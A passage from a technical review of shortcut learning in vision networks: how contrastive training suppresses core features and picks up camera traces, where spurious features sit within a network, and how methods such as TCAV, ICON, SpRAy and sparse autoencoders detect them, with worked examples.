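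The fish results are less clear. In several classes the photographs often show a person holding the fish, and BiLRP indicated that all three unsupervised networks matched the people. Kauffmann and colleagues point to the lower accuracy on images with people after rebalancing the classes. But SimCLR did no better on images without people, and CLIP did slightly worse on them. Only Barlow Twins had a drop in accuracy specific to images with people. The errors are stronger evidence, because over 70% of those made by SimCLR and Barlow Twins wrongly assigned an image to one of the six classes where people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

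Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the training method than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train on random crops. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops of it, so the models can reliably match two crops by the person in them. Cropping often removes a logo in the corner. For CLIP, text and faces in an image help to find the right caption. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP differs from the other two in both training data and method, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

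To repair CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. A feature map is a grid of activations that records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Removing one map raised accuracy on the logo images from 80.5% to 83.8%, and removing ten raised it to 85.0% without reducing accuracy on the original images. Removing twenty lowered accuracy by about four points on both sets, so the repair only works if it stops before too many maps are removed. An advantage of this repair is that it benefits every later classifier, whereas correcting one classifier leaves the others unchanged.

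#### Flaws in anomaly detectors

Besides providing representations for classification, unsupervised learning is used for anomaly detection, where a detector learns from normal examples and flags whatever looks unlike them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that scores a photograph of a product by its squared distance, pixel by pixel, from the most similar photographs of undamaged products. On five kinds of product, it achieved an F1 score of 0.92, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

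LRP heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects but also gave some weight to the background. When the researchers split the contributions by spatial frequency, the irrelevant part came mostly from high frequencies, meaning very fine detail and noise. They then switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that smooths out such noise. This improved the images, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Noise had been raising the detector's anomaly scores, so without it many defective products no longer scored high enough. Blurring all the images before training brought F1 back to 0.93. For PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85 with the new shrinking method and reached 0.96 with blurring.

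### Why contrastive training favours dominant features

SimCLR and CLIP both use contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two views of each image in a batch by randomly cropping it, blurring it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give two views of the same image similar representations, and views of different images dissimilar ones. CLIP does the same with an image and its caption.

This objective rewards any feature that helps to find a view's partner in the batch, whether or not it is useful for later tasks. A few features may be enough to do this. Eight yes-or-no features have 256 combinations, so in principle they could distinguish all the images in a batch of 256. Once those features are learned, the others can do little to reduce the loss. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Chen and colleagues built datasets with competing features.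 A few bits of an easy feature that both views shared could weaken or prevent the learning of the others.

Researchers call this feature suppression. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, defines it relative to a family of target features. A representation shows suppression if it misses at least one of them, so the same representation can be adequate for recognising people but not fish.

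HaoChen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with enough data, a form of contrastive learning is equivalent to spectral clustering on a graph. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022), which adds the effect of the network's architecture to that result, describes a graph in which the nodes are views and the edges connect views of the same image. Groupings in the representation follow the clusters in this graph. According to *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026), if a representation has room for k directions, contrastive learning keeps the k along which the two views depend on each other most strongly. These are the top k eigenvectors of BBᵀ, where the matrix B records the dependence between views. The best choice for later tasks is the top k eigenvectors of BΛBᵀ, where Λ records which directions carry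 the signal for those tasks.

Suppose, with made-up values, that photographs of fish have three features and the representation has room for two:

| Feature | Dependence between views | Squared | Weight in later tasks | Squared × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the centre | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Background colour | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Markings on the fish | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |

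Contrastive learning ranks the features by the third column and keeps the person and the background colour. Ranking them by the last column, which reflects the later tasks, would keep the markings and the person. Contrastive training has no access to the weights, so it drops the markings, the feature that matters most for those tasks. Unlike a shortcut in supervised training, this one arises without any correlation with a label while the network learns its representation. The correlation causes harm later, when someone trains a classifier and the core feature is missing or faint.

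### Flattening the spectrum

Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, found a sign of this failure that needs no labels: the network's early reliance on the dominant singular modes of the feature matrix, which are the few directions along which representations vary most. A companion workshop paper, Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues' *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features*, adds evidence that spurious features tend to occupy these directions early in training and leave a representation that varies in few others. Park (2024), in *Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, had already reported that spurious correlations bias networks towards representations of lower effective rank, meaning that they vary along fewer directions.

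The four representations in the Waterbirds example show the same pattern. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure the variance along each main direction, are 5 for the background direction (4, 2) and 1.25 for the bird direction (−1, 2). The background accounts for 80% of the total variance, which is why grouping the points by distance separates land backgrounds from water backgrounds.

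Ghanooni and colleagues add a regularizer, a term in the training loss that pushes these eigenvalues towards equality. In the example, both would become 3.125 if the total stayed the same. Changing the bird would then move a representation as far as changing the background does, so distance would no longer favour a grouping by background. The researchers report consistent gains in robustness and in transfer to other tasks for SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method that trains without dissimilar pairs. The regularizer requires neither labels nor knowledge of the spurious feature.

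Flattening the spectrum assumes that the neglected directions contain something useful. A flat spectrum gives more room to core features that training would otherwise have suppressed, but it could equally give more room to noise. It also leaves the spurious feature in the representation, so a later classifier trained on biased data could still use it.

Shrinking the spurious direction directly carries a different risk, because that direction may also carry information about the class. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind on networks trained with labels. The penalty is the share of total variance that lies along an estimated spurious direction, which would be 0.8 in the example. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it reduced worst-group accuracy to between 0.6% and 46.7%, depending on which of five training methods it was combined with. A penalty that instead removed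 the differences between spurious subgroups within each class gave 61.1% to 82.8%. The comparison used a single random seed, but the gap is large. *BiasFlow* attributes the low accuracy to the loss of class information. In the Waterbirds example, the spurious and class directions are at right angles, so no class information would be lost, but they may not be at right angles in a real network.

### Which camera took the picture

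A person could have noticed the logos and the anglers in the photographs, but Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that people mostly cannot see. Cameras, file compression and resizing all leave slight patterns in the pixels. Earlier work had shown that vision encoders (networks that turn images into representations) carry information about these patterns, and Stojnić and colleagues asked where this sensitivity comes from.

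A linear probe tests whether the representation encodes traces such as the camera model or the level of JPEG compression. A second measure tests whether these traces affect how the network groups images. It labels a test image according to its nearest neighbours among images with known labels, under two conditions. In one, images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image and all others have a different one. In the other, this is reversed. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is the distraction score, which would be zero if compression had no effect on which images lie close together. A similar test for cameras used photographs of the same subjects from smartphones and digital cameras.

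They hypothesised that the traces correlate with what the pictures show. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test the hypothesis, they recompressed the ImageNet training set with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigning one combination to each class. They gave a chosen share of the images the setting of their class and the rest a random one. As that share rose, ResNet-50 networks encoded the JPEG setting more clearly and their distraction scores increased. Strong correlations also reduced their accuracy on ordinary test images. When the setting was independent of the class, the probe did little better than chance, and worse than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. The weak correlations already in ImageNet are therefore enough to have an effect.

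The networks also became better at encoding traces the researchers had not manipulated, including those of resizing, camera make and aperture. A network that learns to use one kind of fine pixel pattern apparently picks up others too. In the extreme case, when the JPEG setting determined the class, two object classes were almost completely mixed in a two-dimensional plot of the representations, and the images were grouped by compression instead.

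For cameras, the team trained CLIP-style networks on three subsets of 6.4 million captioned images with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between topic and camera settings. Stronger correlations consistently raised distraction scores, and weaker ones tended to lower them. The probe results were less consistent. This experiment is also less well controlled than the one with JPEG settings, because the subset with the strongest correlations concentrates each camera setting on a few topics, which also changes the content of the training data.

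The effect is modest under natural conditions. Networks trained on generated images with uniform compression had distraction scores of 2.0 points for JPEG settings and 6.1 for resizing. Stojnić and colleagues call this comparable to training on ImageNet itself. Generated images seem to reproduce the traces in the photographs that the generator learned from. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training reduced the sensitivity, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. These changes affect more than camera traces, so reduced sensitivity to the traces may not explain the whole gain.

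Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise the training method as a cause, while Stojnić and colleagues emphasise correlations in the data. The two accounts are compatible. Stojnić and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence because they varied the correlation and kept the method fixed, but this evidence concerns networks that learn from labels or captions. They found that the DINO family, which learns by matching views without labels or captions, is less sensitive to camera traces but still affected by them. They explain the remaining sensitivity by noting that a trace shared by both views helps to match them, which is the same explanation that Kauffmann and colleagues give for people and crops.

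### Where in the network the spurious features are

Stojnić and colleagues also fitted probes to each of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. Compression and resizing were easy to read after two blocks in every network. In deeper blocks, they became harder to read in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet and even easier to read in the one trained with strong correlations. The early layers of every network pick up the traces, but the networks differ in whether later layers discard them.

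A probe shows what a layer encodes, but not how much the layer contributes to the errors. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured that contribution by training parts of a network on different data. They start with a clean version of a dataset, in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always does. A network trained on the skewed data makes more errors on clean test images than one trained on the clean data, and they test which layers cause the increase.

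Suppose, with made-up values, that they split a network into an extractor, which computes the representation, and a final classifier, and train each part on clean or skewed data:

| Extractor | Classifier | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10% |
| Clean | Skewed | 18% |
| Skewed | Clean | 25% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 40% |

Spurious feature encoding is the extra error from a skewed extractor when the classifier learns from skewed data, here 40 − 18 = 22 points. Core feature forgetting is the extra error from a skewed extractor when the classifier learns from clean data, here 25 − 10 = 15 points. A better classifier could not easily recover these 15 points, because the extractor has lost or weakened the features it would need. "Encoding" here counts only spurious information that leads the classifier into errors, so it is closer to a measure of what the classifier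 uses than to what a probe measures.

Tsoy and Konstantinov applied the same idea to networks divided into six blocks. They trained a clean and a partly skewed network side by side on the same images, sharing some blocks between them so that each block could adapt to its neighbours as it would in normal training. The spurious features were a digit blended strongly or weakly into the corner of small photographs, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA. They tested three convolutional networks, which build features from small patches of the image, and one vision transformer, which uses attention to combine information from across the image.

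No single block accounted for the whole increase in error. With the strongly blended digits, the individual blocks' contributions to encoding mostly added up to more than 100%, while their contributions to forgetting mostly added up to less than 100%, so the blocks depend on one another. When the researchers instead added blocks one at a time from the input upwards, shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding spurious features and deep layers mostly to forgetting core features. This fits the probe results in the camera study, where the traces appeared in early layers and deeper layers determined what happened to them.

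The pattern varied a good deal. In fine-tuned networks, the dataset and architecture explained 87.0% of the variance in where encoding took place, while skew frequency and the optimiser explained 62.3% for forgetting. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that anyone repairing particular layers will have to choose them separately for each dataset and architecture.

#### Individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for spurious features in single neurons of the layer before the answer. Their neuron spurious score measures how much of what a neuron responds to lies on the spurious part of an image. For each image, they use Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, to find the regions that drive the neuron, and keep only the strongest. They then compare these with a mask that outlines the spurious feature. The score of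 neuron i over N images is

s(i) = (1/N) · sum over images of (highlighted area inside the mask / total highlighted area).

A neuron whose highlighted area covers 50 cells of the image, 40 of them inside the mask, scores 0.8 on that image.

The main example is ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. In a fine-tuned ResNet-18, neurons' scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and neurons below 0.2 to the lesion. Those in between responded to either, depending on the image. Disconnecting the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%, which suggests that the patch also affects predictions through the mixed neurons or others.

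In vision transformers, Le and colleagues found it harder to identify a set of neurons that encode only the spurious feature. In plots of the representations, ResNet-18 kept the two classes apart and formed subgroups within each class by background or patch. In the transformer, images from different classes blended together when they shared a background or patch. The transformers were no more robust than the convolutional networks. Their worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 12% and 16%, compared with 22% to 42% for the convolutional networks.

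Both studies found that spurious features are spread over several parts of a network and that the architecture affects where they are. But their measures can give different results for a given neuron or layer. The neuron score measures which part of the input a neuron responds to, and a neuron can respond to the patch without affecting the network's answer. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure the effect on errors but cannot identify which neurons within a block produce it.

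The score also depends on the mask. In Waterbirds the background fills most of the picture, so even a neuron that responded to random places would score high, and the thresholds for small patches would not be very useful. Camera traces run through the whole image, so no mask can separate them from the object. Tsoy and Konstantinov's method could in principle locate these traces, because it needs only a clean and a skewed version of the same images.

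## Detecting which features a network uses

A researcher who suspects that a network uses a particular feature can collect examples of it and test how the network responds. A researcher with no particular feature in mind must first find candidates, usually by grouping heatmaps, errors or activations and looking for what the members of each group share. Tests of a suspected feature are more precise than these searches, and many begin by estimating a concept direction.

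### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a concept direction estimated with a linear probe. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records their activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 pictures of a concept, from a search engine. The CAV, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from striped pictures.

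The next step is to calculate how a small move along v would change the output. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and h the network's raw score for "zebra" as a function of those activations. The sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation. If S is positive, a slightly more "striped" representation would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images for which this holds:

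TCAV = (zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra images).

Any two sets of pictures produce a concept activation vector (CAV), even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In tests of two widely used image networks, they linked stripes to zebras and the colour red to fire engines. The score is the fraction of images on which the concept has a positive effect, so a tiny positive effect on every image gives the maximum score of 1.

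The sensitivity S depends on the gradient of the output, so it should be zero for a concept that the network encodes but ignores. This holds if v is exactly the concept's direction, but correlations in the example pictures can tilt v away from it.

#### A high score for an unused concept

Suppose the last step of the made-up bird network computes 2b − a and answers "waterbird" above 3.5. This network goes by the bird alone. A researcher tests it for the concept "water background", using pictures in which 95% of the water scenes show waterbirds and 95% of the land scenes show landbirds. The researcher estimates the direction by subtracting average activations:

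| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of water pictures | 0.95·(4, 5) + 0.05·(5, 3) | (4.05, 4.90) |
| Average of land pictures | 0.95·(1, 1) + 0.05·(0, 3) | (0.95, 1.10) |
| Estimated water direction | difference of the averages | (3.10, 3.80) |
| Sensitivity to estimated direction | 2 × 3.80 − 3.10 | 4.50 |
| Sensitivity to true direction, (4, 2) | 2 × 2 − 4 | 0 |

The estimated direction is the true water direction plus 0.9 times the bird direction (−1, 2), and the output responds to the bird part. Because the last step is linear, the sensitivity is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 for a concept the network ignores. A classifier that separates these four exact points with the widest margin would find the true direction, but with noisy activations, using the bird as a clue would improve its separation too. Kim and colleagues' significance test would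 not catch the error, because every repetition uses the same concept pictures, with the same excess of waterbirds.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that ordinary classifier concept activation vectors (CAVs) often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that go with the concept but are not necessary for it. It compared them with deliberately misaligned CAVs, which were trained to detect such features.

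If the correlation is with the label, a simple remedy is to take all the pictures from one class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes this as usually necessary. With waterbirds only, the estimated direction is (4, 5) − (0, 3) = (4, 2), and the sensitivity is zero.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) do not separate two concepts that occur together within a class. In CelebA, beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) showed that the CAVs for these two concepts point in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. The paper traces the problem to fitting each CAV independently of the others.

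### ICON decomposition

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) analyses all the concepts together. ICON stands for "independent canonical concepts". The method takes a trained network and a few hundred images from outside the training set, each labelled for every concept. It then divides up the variance of a layer, meaning how much its activations differ from image to image.

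1. Make a table C with one row per image and one column per concept, and add the outcome (the right answer) as another column. Rescale every column, and every activation in the layer's own table H, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Use partial least squares, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of activations, Hu, and the weighted sum of concepts, Cv, that have the largest possible covariance. The weight vectors u and v have length one.
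3. Subtract from H what Hu predicts, and from C what Cv predicts. Repeat on the remainders until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The components found in this way are orthogonal, so their variances add up without overlap.
4. Within each component, rank the concepts by the size of their weights in v. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts Hu, and credit each concept only with the variance it explains beyond the concepts before it.
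5. Add up each concept's credit over all components and divide by the layer's total variance. Report the rest as unexplained.

In symbols, the importance of concept k is

Imp(k) = sum over components i of ‖γi‖² · ΔSS(i, k) / Var(H).

Here ΔSS(i, k) is the credit from step 4, and γi measures how strongly each activation follows component i. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1.

ICON gives the right answer on the output of the bird network. With equal numbers of pictures of each kind of bird, the correlation between background and bird in the biased collection is 0.9. A linear probe on the output therefore predicts the background with an R² of 0.81, accounting for 81% of the variation. In ICON, the bird has the larger weight and comes first in the regression. It explains all the variance, leaving none for the background.

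#### Tests with a planted answer

Rane and colleagues first used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, for which they could calculate the true importance of every concept. They defined importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from intervening on the concept. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the pictures, and many of the others only correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. An error of 0 means exact recovery, and 1 means complete disagreement.

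| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Marginal R² is the variance a concept explains by itself, and partial R² is the explained variance lost when that concept is dropped from a regression on all concepts. Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON in the last layer before the output, while ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images.

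The linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold as those concepts' correlation with a relevant concept went from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's scores rose by a factor of 1.2 at most. The comparison with probes and CAVs somewhat favours ICON, because the true answer is a share of variance and probe and CAV scores are not, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing ICON with the two R² measures is fairer.

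The researchers then trained ten networks on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, inserting an artificial microscope-lens artifact into a different share of the melanoma images for each network, from 0% to 90%. ICON's estimate of the artifact's importance in the output rose from about 0% to 43% across these networks.

They also checked for false alarms by auditing the clean network, which was trained without the artifact, on images where the artifact correlated with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's importance score for the artifact stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's reached 12%. A timestamp that appeared in no training set gave a similar result. ICON's score stayed below 1%, while CAV scores were about 9% with one method of estimating the direction and ranged from 0.5% to 11% with another.

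All these percentages leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more of the total in the hidden layers. In the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas.

Comparing layers shows whether a network uses a feature or only encodes it better than examining any single layer does. Both networks encoded the artifact in their early layers, as any network that processes the image would. The clean network filtered it out in later layers, while the other retained it through to the output.

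#### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues then audited two networks trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Nobody knew which features these networks used. The audit covered 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure and scanner settings.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and binge drinking explained essentially nothing more once sex was accounted for. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to binge drinking and several health-related concepts too, so it left open whether the network had found a real sign of binge drinking. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports the ICON result, but only indirectly, because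 the retrained network is different from the one they audited and the comparison shows what training extracts from each sample.

The other network predicted a person's age with an average error of 2.89 years. Medical researchers use the gap between predicted and actual age as a possible sign of disease, so a gap caused by a shortcut could be mistaken for one. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe also ranked employment status, sex and household income highly.

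Two checks covered the eight concepts that one or both methods ranked highest after age. In one, Rane and colleagues compared the network's error on ordinary samples with its error on samples where the concept no longer correlated with age. This was possible for six concepts, and the average difference was at most 0.07 years and never significant. The other, more sensitive check tested whether the prediction still depended on a concept once age and the other seven concepts were known. It did for scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three after age. Only reaction time was also in the probe's top five.

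These results are good evidence that employment, sex and income ranked highly in the probe because they correlate with age. They are weaker evidence that the network uses no shortcuts, because more than a fifth of the output's variance is unexplained and the audit can only detect concepts on its list.

#### What the method can miss

ICON finds only linear encodings. A concept that is encoded nonlinearly or missing from the list adds to the unexplained share, and the method cannot distinguish these two cases.

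Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms, and it can hide a real shortcut. Suppose a network's output is the bird signal plus 0.8 times the background signal, where both are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.9. ICON gives the bird 96% of the variance and the background 4%, even though the network relies on the background almost as much as on the bird. If the network relied slightly more on the background, the shares would be roughly reversed.

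The outcome also competes for shared variance, so the risk is greatest when a shortcut nearly always agrees with the right answer in the audit images. In the test where the artifact's importance rose to 43%, only 10% of the melanomas in the audit images carried it, and the correlation was 0.30. Audits that use ICON to look for shortcuts should likewise include many images in which the suspected feature and the right answer disagree.

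A feature can also explain much of the variance in a hidden layer without affecting the output, because later layers may not use it. Even when a feature explains a large share of the variance in the output, its effect on accuracy can be modest. For example, the network with the strongest planted shortcut lost 7.0 points of accuracy when the artifact was absent. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's candidates with targeted tests.

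### Editing the input and ablating a direction

The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and observe the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for this purpose. They start with images that lack the feature and that the network does not assign to the class the feature accompanied in training. They then add the feature and measure the fraction of images that switch to that class. They treat a network as reliant on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as not reliant on it if the score is below 0.1.

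A high score proves that adding the feature changes the network's answers on those images, but not which layer is responsible. The test also requires an edit that changes only the feature. A hospital tag is easy to paste onto an X-ray, but nobody can edit a brain scan to change only the patient's sex, so Rane and colleagues resampled their data instead. Even a pasted tag adds edges that could affect the answers, so a careful tester would paste an irrelevant patch as a control.

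Ablating a direction in a chosen layer locates the effect. If the output changes, later layers depend on something that lies along that direction. Whether it is the suspected concept depends on how good the estimate of the direction is. Removing the true water direction, (4, 2), from the bird-only network leaves 2b − a unchanged for every picture. Removing the tilted estimate, (3.10, 3.80), has a misleading result:

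| Image | 2b − a before | After removing the tilted direction | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1 | −0.3 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 1 | −4.0 | landbird |
| Waterbird on land | 6 | 3.9 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on water | 6 | 0.1 | landbird |

After the intervention, the network fails on waterbirds over water but still recognises them on land, as it would if it had relied on the water. Intervening on activations therefore gives better causal evidence than a probe, but if the probe misidentified the concept, the intervention will be misinterpreted too. An unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the feature, because the network may also encode it along other directions.

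The two interventions compensate for each other's weaknesses when used together. If editing the input and ablating the direction cause the same errors on the same images, a tilted direction is unlikely to explain those errors. Both interventions test a network on a task it already performs, whereas the inductive bias probe, discussed later with planetary motion, tests how a network generalises when it learns a new task.

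### Finding features nobody suspected

#### Clustering heatmaps

Checking heatmaps one at a time can miss a shortcut, because many images do not contain the spurious feature and their heatmaps look fine. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced SpRAy and described a well-known network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

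The input is a heatmap for every image, usually of one class. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps and computes the similarity of each to its nearest neighbours, for instance as

s(i, j) = exp(−‖hi − hj‖² / 2σ²),

where hi and hj are two heatmaps and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, heatmaps 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.88, and heatmaps 3 apart have one of 0.01. Pairs that are not neighbours get zero. The similarities form a graph, and SpRAy computes the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, I − D⁻¹S, that have the smallest eigenvalues. (S holds the similarities, and D the sum of each row.) Each image's entries in these eigenvectors serve as its coordinates for an ordinary clustering algorithm. The output is a set of clusters, and a person looks at examples from each to work out what decision rule it represents.

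In Delzer and Bender's illustration, half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits are red and all other digits are white. SpRAy splits the zeros into two clusters, one where the network uses colour and one where it uses shape.

The eigenvalues help when there are many classes to check. Two completely separate groups of heatmaps produce exactly two eigenvalues of zero, so a large gap after the first few eigenvalues suggests that the network uses distinct rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses this gap to rank classes for inspection. The heatmaps usually come from LRP, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that any explanation method can produce them.

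Delzer and Bender add that heatmaps over a deeper layer's activations can separate features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. BiLRP and the neuron spurious score also start from heatmaps, but neither sorts images into groups.

SpRAy is still used in medical imaging. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to both scans and heatmaps, and traced shortcuts to skull-stripping, a routine step that removes everything but the brain from a scan. These shortcuts came from preparing the data, so a list of patient characteristics would not include them.

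In their own experiments, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Their training sets had 800 images, with only 8 in a minority group, and eight heatmaps can easily be grouped into a larger cluster and missed. SpRAy is therefore least reliable when spurious correlations are strong, which is also when networks rely on them most.

#### Searching for groups of errors

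A shortcut causes errors on minority groups, so another approach is to look for misclassified images that have something in common. *Domino* (2022) needs only the images, their labels and the network's predictions. It represents the images with a separate model trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, and fits a mixture model that clusters them by both content and errors. Because text and images share a representation space, Domino can describe a cluster in words. For the background rule on Waterbirds, it would ideally produce a cluster described as "a duck in a forest".

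In its own evaluation, *Domino* outperformed earlier methods at both representing and clustering the images. It leaves open how to find weak groups, whose error rate is only slightly raised. It also needs minority examples that the network misclassifies, so it would find no minority group in the Waterbirds variant without minority images if the held-out images also lacked them.

*RaVL* (2024) looks for features within images that fine-tuned vision-language models use. It divides images into regions, groups similar ones, and identifies the groups that contribute to errors. In controlled experiments, it identified 191% more correlations than earlier methods, or nearly three times as many. Calculating its miss rate from this figure would require the baseline. If earlier methods had found 10% of the correlations, RaVL would have found 29%, and if they had found 30%, it would have found 87%.

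A newer approach examines the network rather than its errors. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds a graph of the concepts that a vision transformer encodes and the strength of the connections between them. It then flags concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. Without human annotation, it found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a transformer trained on ImageNet. This criterion excludes shortcuts that are also common in the real world. For example, waterbirds spend time near water, so the method might not flag a network's reliance on water to identify them.

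#### Looking through sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide candidates without using either heatmaps or errors. A common version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Here h is the list of activations, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b until ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z is a feature. To name a feature, a researcher collects the images that activate it most and looks for what they share.

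*BlueGlass* (2025) inspected the 64 strongest examples for each feature in Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects in photographs. One feature responded strongly to regions containing hands. This suggests that the network may sometimes use a hand as a cue for an object that people hold, but inspection alone cannot confirm it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats such features as hypotheses to test.

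If the images are labelled, a program can do part of the search. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about construction workers near excavators, ranks features by how well they detect a worker, an excavator or the spatial relation between them. It then evaluates the ranked features on separate images. Among thousands of features, some will match a label by chance, and the separate images help to expose them.

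Correlated concepts also make it harder to detect which features a network uses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features and set the number of active features incorrectly. The autoencoders mixed part of one feature into another when the two were positively correlated, but not when they were uncorrelated. For Waterbirds, a "waterbird" feature would therefore contain some water. Someone looking at the images that activate it most strongly would see mostly ducks on lakes and could not tell whether the network uses the bird or the water.

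### How often planted shortcuts go unnoticed

Few studies have measured how often detection methods miss a known shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues did so by adding three signals to images of one class: a small tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, they tested four heatmap methods, TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. They simulated an unknown signal by comparing explanations of networks that relied on the signal with explanations of normal networks, on images without the signal.

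| Method | Known tag or stripes | Known blur | Unknown signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | found, with false alarms | not reliably found | not reliably found |
| TCAV | found | missed | missed |
| Ranking training images | found | found | missed |

False alarms are a serious problem for heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag. With the simplest method on dog photographs, the match was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. A heatmap can highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the network uses it. The study did not test LRP, the method SpRAy relies on, so its result does not directly apply to SpRAy.

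They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, people who had not been warned about possible spurious signals gave it a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so they were more doubtful with explanations but did not clearly reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

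*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure that applies to every kind of explanation and argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals. However, the user study tested whether people notice a difference between explanations, which is a harder standard to meet than a measurable difference.

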